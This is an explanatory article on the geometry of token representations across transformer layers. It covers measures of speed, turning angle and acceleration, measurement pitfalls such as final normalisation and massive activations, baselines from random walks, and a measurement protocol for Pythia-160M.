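# How token representations move through the layers of language models: speed, turning and convergence

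## What it means for a token to move through a language model

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes, for every token (a fragment of text) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model represents each token of the text as a long list of numbers, which a few dozen layers revise one after another. If the list is treated as the coordinates of a point, the point moves at every layer. Since about 2024, researchers have measured how fast these points move, how sharply they turn, and whether neighbouring paths draw together. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) took the idea from neuroscience, where researchers often follow the joint activity of many neurons as a single moving point instead of asking what each neuron stands for.

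### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

*Tokens* are fragments of text, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. A table called the embedding gives each token in the vocabulary a starting vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in Pythia-160M, a small open model that researchers often use for experiments, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the embedded tokens through a stack of *blocks*, or *layers*, of the same design. Each block has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then takes the weighted average of vectors computed from their states. In "he walked the", information about "walked" can reach the position of "the" only through attention. The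 second part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length.

Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used the name *residual stream* for the running sum. At any depth the residual stream of a token equals its embedding plus everything that the blocks so far have added. The *state* of a token is its residual-stream vector after a given block. With h(l) for the state after l blocks and f_l for what the next block computes, the update is

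h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

Because of attention, f_l also depends on the states of earlier tokens, so the h(l) inside the brackets stands for those states as well as the token's own. f_l is the sum of an attention contribution and a feed-forward contribution, and the second is computed after the first has been added to the stream (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*). Some researchers also record the state between these two steps. Fernando and Guitchounts did, so they have 64 states per token from Llama's 32 blocks.

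Current models also normalise the vector before each part, commonly by dividing it by the root-mean-square of its entries, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). Only the part's input is normalised, and its output is added to the original state. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write this as x + F(Norm(x)). Each part therefore responds to the directions of the vectors that reach it and not to their lengths, which matters for every measurement of speed. If all the vectors that reach the attention part were doubled, attention would add exactly what it added before, but that addition would be half as large relative to the state. The same holds for the feed-forward part and the vector that reaches it. States do get longer with depth in such models, and each layer's share shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*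 (2026) points out.

After the last block, the model normalises the result once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to give each token a score. The softmax function then raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities that add up to one. The prediction comes from the state of the last token alone. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) gives the example "he walked the dog", where the model predicts "dog" at the position of "the". The vector at that position starts as the embedding of "the" and ends as the vector from which the model produces "dog".

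### Layer number as time

In a plain transformer, each block computes its update from the current token states alone, so earlier blocks affect it only through what they left in the stream. Because the current states determine the next ones, as in many physical systems, we can treat the layer number as time. The update also has the same form as a step of Euler's method, which computes a path by repeatedly working out the velocity at the current position and adding that velocity times a short time interval. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the transformer as Euler's method with an interval of one layer, the tokens as particles, and attention as the force between them.

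The steps are discrete, so no state exists between one layer and the next, and there are few of them (between 6 and about 100, by Farid's count). Each layer also has its own trained weights, so the rule of motion changes at every step.

Both limits restrict how well terms borrowed from dynamical systems apply to language models. For instance, an attractor is a state to which nearby paths return, but the term has its textbook meaning only when a fixed rule can run forever. Adding layers also does not necessarily bring the stack closer to a smooth flow. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives examples of simple networks whose final state stays half a unit away from the continuous solution however many layers they have. The paper does show convergence to a smooth flow for networks with linear residual functions and suitable starting weights,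 but trained transformers are very different from these networks.

Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. In DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek, 2026), each token has several parallel vectors. A layer takes a weighted combination of them as input and adds its output back with another set of weights. A further matrix mixes the parallel vectors with one another, so a vector can change even where the layer adds nothing. The Kimi team replaced the sum with a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs, which gives a block access to more than the current state. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) develops this architecture further. Most published measurements of token paths come from models with the plain sum, such as Pythia, Llama and Qwen2.5, and may not apply unchanged to these newer designs.

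### A path in two dimensions

The *path* of a token is the sequence of its states from the embedding to the output of the last block. A *step* is the difference between two successive states, and in a plain transformer it equals what the block added. *Speed* is the length of a step, either raw or divided by the length of the state before the step (relative speed). The *turning angle* is the angle between one step and the next. It is 0 degrees if the path goes straight on, 90 if the two steps are perpendicular, and 180 if the second step points in the opposite direction to the first.

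Take a toy model with three blocks whose vectors have only two entries, and a token that starts at (3, 0).

| Block | State before | Step | State after | Speed | Relative speed | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 4 | 1.33 | none yet |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 5 | 1.00 | 37° |
| 3 | (6, 8) | (9, 0) | (15, 8) | 9 | 0.90 | 53° |

To get the first angle, multiply the two steps entry by entry and add: 0×3 + 4×4 = 16. Divide by the product of their lengths, 4×5 = 20. The result, 0.8, is the cosine of 37 degrees.

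Raw speed more than doubles from the first block to the last, while relative speed falls by a third, because the state grows faster than the steps do. Whether tokens "accelerate" through a model therefore depends on which speed is meant. *Acceleration* can also mean either the change in speed, which is +1 and then +4 in the table, or the vector difference between successive steps, which is (3, 0) and then (6, −4), with lengths 3 and 7.2. A path that turns steadily at constant speed has zero acceleration in the first sense but nonzero acceleration in the second.

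Blocks 2 and 3 receive the same vector for this token after normalisation, because the states (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way. Their steps still differ because the blocks have different weights (and because attention may bring in something different from the other tokens). For the prediction, suppose the vocabulary has two words, "dog" with the row (1, 0) and "cat" with the row (0, 1). The final state (15, 8) normalises to (1.25, 0.67), which are the scores for the two words, and softmax gives "dog" 64% and "cat" 36%.

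### Three things called a trajectory

Papers use "trajectory" for at least three different things. If the states are arranged in a grid, with one column for each token of the text and one row for each layer, a token's path runs down a column. Jaca and colleagues call this path the vertical trajectory.

A second group of researchers fixes a layer and follows its row from one token's state to the next. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, compute turning angles along these row trajectories with the same formula as for layers, and find that the trajectories straighten in the middle layers when the text is natural language. But a step along a row is the difference between two tokens' states, which no part of the model adds to anything, whereas a step down a column is a vector that a block computed and added.

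The third object is text that the model generates. Each new token joins the input, all the layers run again, and the trajectory records how some vector changes as the text gets longer. *Chaos in reason* follows the newest token's state at a fixed layer, which gives the "horizontal" trajectory. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses whole sentences as steps and assembles roughly 9,800 trajectories with about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions from eight models. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) also follows written reasoning from step to step, so its velocity and curvature describe the written argument, not a token's path through the layers.

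Results about one of these objects do not carry over to another. The clearest evidence comes from Jaca and colleagues, who slightly changed the input vectors of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and tracked the disturbance across layers and across generated text. Across layers, it grew quickly at first, levelled off, and shrank again near the end. Across generated text, it typically stayed hidden while the disturbed and undisturbed runs chose the same tokens, then jumped when their choices differed.

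Turning along rows and turning down columns sometimes change together. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured the two separately in Qwen3-4B and found that both fell at the last word of a sentence. Measuring only one would not have shown this. They tested one model, on English stories.

Quemy's paths run across layers, but each is an average over many positions in a large body of text. The "dog" path averages the states at every position where "dog" comes next, such as "the" in one sentence and "her" in another. For these mean paths, a rule with one matrix and one constant vector per layer comes within about 3% of the best that a nonlinear rule can do. For individual states, the typical shortfall is 17%. The context-dependent part of each block's update largely cancels in the mean, so a smooth average path is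 little evidence that any single token's path is smooth.

### Addition and learning

These measurements could show a good deal of regularity even in a model that has learned nothing. In two dimensions, two random directions can meet at any angle. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between them typically differs from zero by about 1/64, which puts the angle within a degree or two of 90. Lombardo and colleagues find that, in eight models, each block's update is nearly perpendicular to the existing state, as random vectors would also be.

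Unrelated steps in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly at right angles, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' rule. After a hundred steps of length one, the state is about ten units long, and the hundredth step is only a tenth of that length and turns the state by about six degrees. So even without training, the state grows, its relative speed falls and neighbouring states look alike. Such a path also seems to occupy few dimensions. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) raises this caution about a different kind of path, produced by compressing text into vectors. In its smaller models, much of the apparent low dimensionality was compatible with a random walk.

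Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted a single matrix to predict each state in Qwen2.5-3B from the one before. On five school and university subjects, its predictions were off by 19.0% on average, compared with 24.5% for assuming that the state doesn't change. Most of the matrix's apparent success therefore comes from the next state being the old one plus a small change.

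Some evidence suggests that learned computation also shapes these paths. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) compared layer paths with synthetic ones built from random directions, and in every model the real paths had markedly more turning angles below 80 or above 100 degrees. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found that token paths in trained models lie closer to straight lines than paths in the same architectures with random weights. Addition alone cannot explain this difference, since both kinds of model add. For each measurement of speed, turning or convergence, we therefore need to ask which regularities come from learned computation and which follow from adding vectors in a high-dimensional space.

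## Recording the path and choosing what to compare it with

Two people can run the same model on the same text and report different speeds and angles because they stored different vectors. The usual starting point is the list described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which holds the embedding output followed by one entry per layer. Each of several later choices also changes the measurements.

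### Which tokens to keep

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) follow only the last token, because only its state produces the prediction. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks, run thousands of them through a 355-million-parameter GPT-2, and keep one path from each. Each run also computes the paths of the other 49 tokens. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) uses every position that has a next token to predict. Paths from the same text are not independent, because attention passes information between tokens, so error bars should be based on the number of texts, not tokens.

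*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) averages the states of all tokens in a prompt at each layer and follows that average from layer to layer. This makes prompts of different lengths comparable, but the average's path can have a different shape from the tokens' paths. Suppose one token takes the steps (1, 1) and then (1, −1), while another takes (1, −1) and then (1, 1). Each path turns by 90 degrees, but their average takes the step (1, 0) twice and doesn't turn.

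The first token needs separate treatment because it usually carries *massive activations*. These are a handful of entries in a trained transformer's residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical entry. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) links them to attention. Attention weights must add up to one, so when no earlier token is relevant, the weight collects on a token with little content, usually the first, and that token carries the massive activations.

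If one of a vector's 1,536 entries is a thousand times the typical size, the vector is about 25 times as long as its neighbours, because a normal vector is about √1,536 ≈ 39 times as long as a typical entry. In a ten-token average, that token outweighs the other nine combined. The token also takes an enormous step at the block that creates the entry, which makes its later steps look tiny relative to the state. Most researchers would therefore want to leave this token out. It is not always the first token, so McClendon and colleagues look for it in each model. The entries that carry the massive activations also differ between training runs (three runs of Pythia-410m share none of their top three), but in a finished model they stayed the same across ten unrelated passages, so a few texts are enough to find them.

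Other tokens also have some unusually large entries, which can dominate an angle. For example, two steps with 1,000 random entries of +1 or −1 meet at about 90 degrees, but adding 100 to the same entry of both reduces the angle to about 25 degrees. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports this problem in comparing a direction in one model with the same direction in a model trained from it. With raw vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across eight splits of the data. After each entry was divided by its standard deviation, the cosine was 0.82 ± 0.01. The turning angle uses the same formula, so it is worth computing with and without this scaling.

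### Whole blocks or half-blocks

A researcher can store the state after each block, or also the state between attention and the feed-forward network. Fernando and Guitchounts stored both in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the feed-forward steps were consistently longer than the attention steps, so a speed profile at this resolution alternates between lower and higher values.

The choice of recording points also affects the angles. Suppose attention adds (1, 0) and the feed-forward network adds (0, 2) in every block. Recorded after whole blocks, the path is a straight line with steps of length 2.24. Recorded at half-blocks, it turns by 90 degrees at every step and is a third longer. Both descriptions are correct, but their measurements aren't comparable. Pythia models have no half-block state to record, because attention and the feed-forward network read the same input in parallel.

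### Before or after the last normalisation

Some software applies the final normalisation, which follows the last block, to the output it records for the last layer. Tsatsos found that in the Hugging Face code for Llama and Qwen2 models, the last entry in the list of hidden states is already normalised but the others are not.

In the toy path (3, 0), (3, 4), (6, 8), (15, 8), the last step is (9, 0), with length 9 and a turn of 53 degrees. If the software returns the normalised final state, (1.25, 0.67), instead of (15, 8), the last step becomes (−4.75, −7.33). Its length hardly changes, at 8.7, but the turn is now 176 degrees. The path appears to reverse, although no block caused a reversal.

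Pandey and colleagues use the full list for three models, and two of them, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, run on this Llama and Qwen2 code, so their last step probably includes the normalisation. Sarfati and colleagues deliberately left the final normalisation out of their paths, yet the last layer in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 did not follow the pattern of the earlier layers, which they suspected was due to fine-tuning. A normalised last entry would also produce such a break, though they reported none in Llama 2, which normalises in the same way. In Quemy's fitted law of motion for Pythia, a nonlinear rule beats a linear one by the widest margin at the merged last step.

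Part of the jump at the last layer is real. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) reports that the last layer moves the state markedly further than the middle layers do. Normalising the state by accident can exaggerate or hide this jump, so the raw state is the one to store. A hook (a small function that the software calls with a layer's output) on the last block can capture it. Applying the model's own final normalisation to the captured vector should then reproduce the library's last entry.

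### Lengths or directions, one context or many

Blocks respond far more to a state's direction than to its length, so it can make sense to divide every state by its length and study the path on a sphere. For example, the states (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) lie on a straight line with equal steps. Once divided by their lengths, they move along a circular arc in steps of 45, 18 and 8 degrees, so the path slows down, and it turns by 32 and then 13 degrees between steps. A step from (3, 4) to (6, 8) has length 5 in the raw stream but length 0 on the sphere, because only the state's length changes. Raw steps are what the blocks added, while directions are closer to what the next block uses.

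The remaining choice is whether to follow one token in one text or an average over many contexts. Quemy computed one average for each of the 25,268 next tokens that occurred at least five times in 25,000 Wikipedia articles cut to 128 tokens. Averages over few occurrences are noisy. To measure the noise, Quemy split each token's occurrences into two random halves and compared the two averages at the final layer. The noise was 40% of the typical distance between different tokens for tokens seen five times, 21% for those seen ten to a hundred times, and 2% for those seen more than a thousand times. Differences between rare and common words on such paths therefore partly reflect differences in noise.

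### The push that all tokens share

In Pythia-160M, Quemy found that a median of 76% of the *energy* (squared length) of the averaged steps came from a movement common to all tokens, and the rest came from each token's own smaller movement.

To see what the figure means, write the step of token v at a given layer as

d_v = m + r_v,

where m is the mean step over all tokens and r_v is what remains. The remainders average to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the mean squared length splits in two:

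mean |d_v|² = |m|² + mean |r_v|².

The share due to the common movement, or *shared push*, is |m|² divided by the left-hand side. When this share is 76%, the shared push is 0.87 times as long as a typical step (the square root of 0.76), and the token's own part is 0.49 times as long. If two different tokens take steps of similar length, the angle between those steps is then about 40 degrees (a cosine of about 0.76), compared with 90 degrees for unrelated steps.

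If most of each layer's step is the same vector for every token, the turning angle is mostly the angle between two vectors that don't depend on the token, so measuring 25,000 paths comes close to measuring one turn 25,000 times. Adding the same vector to every state also distorts the cosines between them, though it leaves their distances unchanged. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine of 0.995.

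To remove the push, we compute the mean step over many tokens for each pair of successive layers and subtract it from every step between those layers. Subtracting each layer's mean state from all the states at that layer gives exactly the same steps. It is better to compute the mean on one set of texts and subtract it on another. If only ten paths supply their own mean, the ten remainders must add up to zero, which by itself gives them an average cosine of about −0.11 with one another.

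Quemy tested the correction on a synthetic cloud in which every point took a step in a direction known in advance. The measured alignment had a cosine of 0.90. Adding a shared push of the size seen in Pythia lowered it to 0.42, and subtracting the mean step brought it back to 0.90.

The 76% comes from one small model, using paths averaged over contexts. Averaging cancels the part of each step that depends on the particular text. In a single path, that part adds to the energy but not to the shared push, so the shared push should account for a smaller share of the energy. That share is still unlikely to be negligible, because Sarfati and colleagues found that the single-token paths of 1,000 chunks in GPT-2 clustered tightly around a common path.

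### Three angles to expect from geometry alone

A turning angle of 95 degrees could be large or small, depending on what one expected. Three simple paths give reference values.

On a straight line, successive steps point the same way, so the turning angle is 0 whatever their lengths.

In a random walk, the direction of each step is independent of the one before, and opposite directions are equally likely. Reversing a step changes its angle with the previous step from θ to 180° − θ, so the average angle between consecutive steps is 90°. *A de Finetti-style Result for Polygons Drawn from the Symmetric Measure* (2014) states this for random chains in any number of dimensions. The number of dimensions, d, affects only how far individual angles scatter around this average. The cosine typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.036, or about two degrees, when d is 768.

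The states of the last reference path are independent random points around a fixed centre, not sums of earlier steps. Each lies at an average squared distance s² from the centre. For three successive points x₀, x₁ and x₂, measured from the centre, the steps are x₁ − x₀ and x₂ − x₁. When we average their dot product, every product of two different points vanishes, leaving only −|x₁|², which averages −s². Each step has an average squared length of 2s², so the cosine is −s²/2s² = −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. The second step tends to undo part of the first because a point far out on one side is usually followed by one closer to the centre.

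A path between a random walk and a series of independent points has an average angle between successive steps of 90 to 120 degrees. If each state keeps a fraction ρ of the previous state's offset from the centre and adds enough fresh noise to keep the cloud the same size, the cosine of this angle is −(1 − ρ)/2. When ρ is one half, the angle is about 104 degrees. An average above 90 degrees can indicate a pull towards a centre, but two blocks that partly cancel each other would also produce it.

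Real steps spread unevenly over the 768 or 4,096 dimensions, which widens the scatter around 90 degrees. The scatter depends on the *participation ratio*, which is the square of the summed variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. Vectors that vary equally in 33 directions have a ratio of 33, however many entries they have. The cosine between two unrelated steps then scatters by about one over the square root of the ratio, here 0.17, or ten degrees. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the spread obtained by shuffling the data was widest where the participation ratio was lowest, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.98 across models. In most of the models the spread grew with depth, so a fixed reference of 90 degrees was least reliable in the late layers.

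*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* reports more angles below 80 and above 100 degrees than evenly spread random directions would produce. In a random walk with a participation ratio of 33, about a third of the angles would also fall outside that range, so the excess may show only that real steps occupy fewer dimensions.

### Controls that use the model itself

The geometry of the paths cannot by itself show what training contributed, so the usual test is to run the same text through the same architecture with random weights. When Sarfati and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the paths still moved away from their starting points, but they ran straight and nearly parallel, and the statistical regularities of the trained model disappeared. When they randomized only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped advancing at layer 12 and drifted around that spot.

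The straight paths that Sarfati and colleagues reported seem to contradict Aubry and colleagues, who found that training makes paths straighter. But Sarfati and colleagues judged the shape from plots, which can show only a few of the 1,024 dimensions. Aubry and colleagues computed a line-shape score from the full vectors, which is more reliable. Resetting weights also changes how long the steps are relative to the state, so a trained model can differ from the random-weight model without differing in direction.

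Another common control is to shuffle the layers, which keeps all the states of a path but destroys their order. For turning angles, this always gives 120 degrees on average, even if the original path was perfectly straight. Three successive states form a triangle, and the turning angle is 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle at the middle state. After shuffling, each of the three states is equally likely to be in the middle. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, so the middle angle averages 60 and the turning angle averages 120.

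Pandey and colleagues report that all their effects, including a difference in turning angle between kinds of prompt, vanish when they shuffle the layers. The difference in turning angle had to vanish, because shuffling brings the average angle to 120 degrees for both kinds of prompt. The control shows that layer order matters, but it doesn't test whether the effects come from learning. Their comparison with an untrained model is much more informative. They also shuffle category labels among prompts to test whether paths of related prompts are closer together than paths of arbitrarily grouped ones.

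Changing the text isolates what language contributes to the path. Fernando and Guitchounts shuffle all the tokens in each passage except the beginning-of-text token, which removes the grammar but keeps the vocabulary. Their shuffle can also change the last token, and therefore the starting point of the path they record. Keeping the last token in place too would avoid this.

Sarfati and colleagues also feed GPT-2 random tokens from its vocabulary. The resulting paths gather around a route similar to the one for *Walden*, but a flat boundary separates the two sets of paths at every layer. Much of the common route therefore comes from the model regardless of the input, which fits with a large push shared by all inputs, and the text determines a smaller displacement from that route.

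### A protocol for an open model

Pythia-160M is a good model to begin with, because it has only 12 blocks and runs on an ordinary computer.

1. Cut a long text into 3,000 chunks of 50 tokens, so that no chunk needs padding. Run them through the model and store the embedding output and the state after each block for every token. In 16-bit numbers this takes about 3 gigabytes.
2. Capture the output of the last block with a hook, before the final normalisation. Check that applying the normalisation gives the library's last entry.
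3. Find the positions with the largest entries on a few chunks, and drop those positions everywhere.
4. Compute the steps. Estimate the mean step for each pair of layers on half of the chunks and subtract it from the steps of the other half. Keep the uncorrected steps too.
5. Compute speeds and turning angles for each path first, and only then take medians across paths. Repeat the angles with each entry divided by its standard deviation at that layer.
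6. For a baseline at each layer, pair one token's step with the *next* step of a randomly chosen token from another chunk. With the mean steps removed, this gives about 90 degrees, with the scatter that the layer's own steps produce. With the mean steps left in, it gives the turn that all tokens share.
7. Repeat everything with random weights, using several random seeds, and with shuffled tokens, keeping the first and last in place.

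The write-up should state these choices in a sentence or two, because readers cannot work them out from the results. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026), which measures state length in three instruction-tuned models, specifies that it uses the last non-padding token, records the output of each sampled block before the final normalisation, and counts the embedding output as layer 0.

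## Measuring speed and acceleration

The simplest measurement of a path is how far the token's representation moves at each layer. Researchers measure this motion in at least four ways, and on the same path some of these measures can rise while others fall.

### Four measures of the same motion

*Raw speed*, |h(l+1) − h(l)|, is the measure to use for comparing the sizes of the blocks' outputs.

*Relative speed*, which is raw speed divided by |h(l)|, shows how large the addition was next to what the stream already held.

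*Angular speed* is the angle between the states h(l) and h(l+1), whereas the turning angle compares two steps. A straight path has a turning angle of 0, but the direction of the state can still change at every layer.

Of these three, angular speed is closest to what the next block responds to, because the block normalises its input. Normalisation first scales every vector to the same length, which is √d for a vector with d entries, according to *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024). It then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain, which stretches the sphere of possible inputs into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes formally.

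*Vector acceleration* is h(l+1) − 2h(l) + h(l−1), which is one step minus the step before it. It measures how differently two successive blocks changed the state. A baseline is especially important here because acceleration is large even in a random walk at constant speed, where two unrelated steps of length 1 differ by a vector of length √2 ≈ 1.41. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports that successive steps in trained models are also only weakly related, so a profile of vector acceleration mostly repeats the profile of raw speed, about 1.4 times higher.

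Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, use "acceleration" in its other sense, to mean the change in raw speed, and call the change in acceleration *jerk*.

The old state, the step and the new state form a triangle, which ties the first three measures together. Write g for the factor by which the state's length grows, r for relative speed and θ for angular speed. The law of cosines gives

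r² = 1 + g² − 2g cos θ.

If the length stays the same (g = 1), the relative speed r and the angular speed θ each determine the other. If the length changes, relative speed depends on both turning and the change in length. For example, a state that doubles in length without turning has a relative speed of 1 and an angular speed of 0.

### A spiral that seems to accelerate

Suppose a state moves along a path in a plane, turning by 10 degrees and growing 5% in length at every layer. With g = 1.05 and cos 10° ≈ 0.985, the formula gives r² ≈ 0.034, so the relative speed is about 0.19 at every layer. Raw speed is the relative speed times the length of the state, so it also grows by 5% per layer, or by a factor of 1.05³¹ ≈ 4.5 over 31 layers.

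| Measure | Start of a 32-block model | End of a 32-block model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the state before the step | 1.00 | 4.54 |
| Raw speed | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Relative speed | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Angular speed | 10° | 10° |
| Length of the vector acceleration | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Every block on this path changes the direction of the state by the same 10 degrees, but a plot of raw speed curves steeply upwards, which could wrongly suggest that the late blocks do more. Plotting raw speed and state length together on a logarithmic scale helps avoid this mistake, because the two lines run parallel whenever relative speed is constant.

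Growth in the state's length can also make a path seem to straighten. Damirchi and colleagues compute a *kinematic curvature*, the length of the vector acceleration divided by the square of the speed. In the spiral, acceleration and speed both grow in proportion to the state's length, so this ratio shrinks to less than a quarter of its starting value, even though the path turns 10 degrees at every step.

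### Longer steps and smaller turns in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts measured raw speed in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages of 100 to 500 characters from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They followed the last token of each passage through 64 recording points, which give 63 steps. Raw speed was nearly flat through the early layers and then rose, most steeply in the last third of the model. They concluded that the residual stream "systematically accelerates".

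The cosine between successive states also rose with depth, so each step turned the state less than the one before. Both results can hold if the state lengthens faster than the steps do. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* reports that the median length of the last token's state is 28 after block 24 and 74 after block 32. That is a 2.6-fold increase over the last quarter of the model, or 13% per block on average, though the growth may be uneven.

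Suppose for simplicity that each step is perpendicular to the state. A step of length 6 turns a state of length 28 by 12 degrees, and the cosine between the old and new states is 0.978. A few blocks later, a step of length 10 turns a state of length 60 by 9.5 degrees, with a cosine of 0.986. Raw speed has risen by two thirds, while the turning angle has shrunk by a fifth.

The final normalisation doesn't cause the rise in raw speed. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the state before each attention part and each feed-forward part, so their last recorded state comes before both the last feed-forward network and the final normalisation. This also means their profile misses the last feed-forward network's update.

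### How much each layer adds to the state

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured relative speed in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Relative speed held roughly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and stayed low until the last few layers, where it rose again. The drop was most pronounced in the attention parts.

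The sudden drop in relative speed near the middle suggests that the blocks before and after it work differently. A smooth decline could be explained by the state getting longer, which shrinks each block's share (a later section discusses why the states grow). The angle between each block's addition and the existing state also suggests a difference. In the first layer the two are nearly perpendicular. In the next layers additions mostly point along the state, and then, for the rest of the first half, they mostly point against it. Near the middle, where relative speed drops, additions begin to reinforce the state again, and they continue to do so in the remaining layers.

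The effect of a given relative speed depends on this alignment. An addition a fifth as long as the state shrinks it by 4% and turns it by 11.5 degrees if their cosine is −0.3, but lengthens it by 8% and turns it by 10.2 degrees if the cosine is +0.3. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, then, the additions are smaller relative to the state, and more of each one changes the state's length. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative cosines as erasure of information and positive ones as reinforcement, but they point out that a block that erases one thing while writing another would look the same as one that only erases.

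Csordás and colleagues found the same mid-model drop in relative speed in Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 8B. Fernando and Guitchounts also studied the 8B model, but they measured raw speed, which rises in the second half of the model, while relative speed falls there until the last few layers. The two studies also used different texts (encyclopedia passages and maths problems), but their results can be explained without that difference. Qwen 3 models behave less uniformly. In the 14B version, late layers keep more of their relative speed than in Llama, and in the 32B version the early layers contribute less than the late ones.

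A block's relative speed is a poor measure of its importance. Csordás and colleagues skipped one block at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a block in the second half, where steps are relatively short, changed the additions of later blocks only a little, so those blocks depend little on one another's results. But it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early block did. When they skipped a block only for earlier tokens, later tokens were barely affected if the block was in the second half, apart from some layers at the very top. The late blocks seem to sharpen the prediction at their own position, where a short step can still change which word is most likely.

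### Large turns at both ends

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports angular speed directly, as the angle between a token's successive states. The measurements cover 4,800 web documents, about two million tokens, run through models of several sizes and families. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 blocks, the first and last blocks each turned the state by nearly 90 degrees. The blocks between them turned it by much smaller, fairly similar angles of around 0.45 radians (26 degrees). The length of the state also changed a lot at the two ends and little in between.

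About 0.4% of the tokens did not follow this pattern. Their states almost stopped turning partway through the model, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of their documents. First tokens usually have massive activations, so an update of ordinary size barely changes their direction.

Much of the first turn may be due to the embeddings being short. In the three models that *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* measured (Pythia was not among them), every embedding was shorter than 1.11, while in one of them the median state was about 41 units long after seven blocks. If the first block adds an unrelated vector ten times as long as the embedding, the state turns by 84 degrees. The first block does supply nearly all of the state that leaves it, but a random vector of the same length would turn the state just as far.

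The true turn in the last block could be smaller or larger than the recorded one, because the experiment took the last state from the software library's own list, where it probably already includes the final normalisation. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) confirmed this for two other models, GPT-2 and T5. Dividing a vector by its length doesn't change its direction, but the normalisation's learned gains can, because they multiply each entry by a different number. Pythia's version also subtracts the mean of the entries, which can turn the vector further.

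The 22 middle turns of about 26 degrees add up to about 570 degrees, more than one and a half full circles. If they all went the same way round, the state would pass its starting direction and carry on. If each went in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the starting and final directions would be about 0.9^22, or 0.1, so the state would end about 84 degrees from where it began. Angular speed is the same in both cases, which is one reason to measure turning angles as well.

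The Qwen2.5 models and the other sizes of Pythia gave similar profiles, though the turns in the middle layers are smaller in deeper models. OPT, Meta's 2022 model family, is an exception because its last block doesn't turn the state by a large angle on average. The researchers suspect that OPT's last few blocks share the work that a single block does in the other models.

### The jump at the last layer

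*Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* examines the large final turn in eight open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen. It measures the turn by *displacement*, (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angular speed. Displacement is 0 if the direction stays the same, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for a reversal. For small angles it grows with the square of the angle, so a jump looks larger in displacement than in degrees. In a 3.4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained, the last layer's displacement was 5.7 times that of the layer three places earlier, which corresponds to turns of about 32 and 13 degrees.

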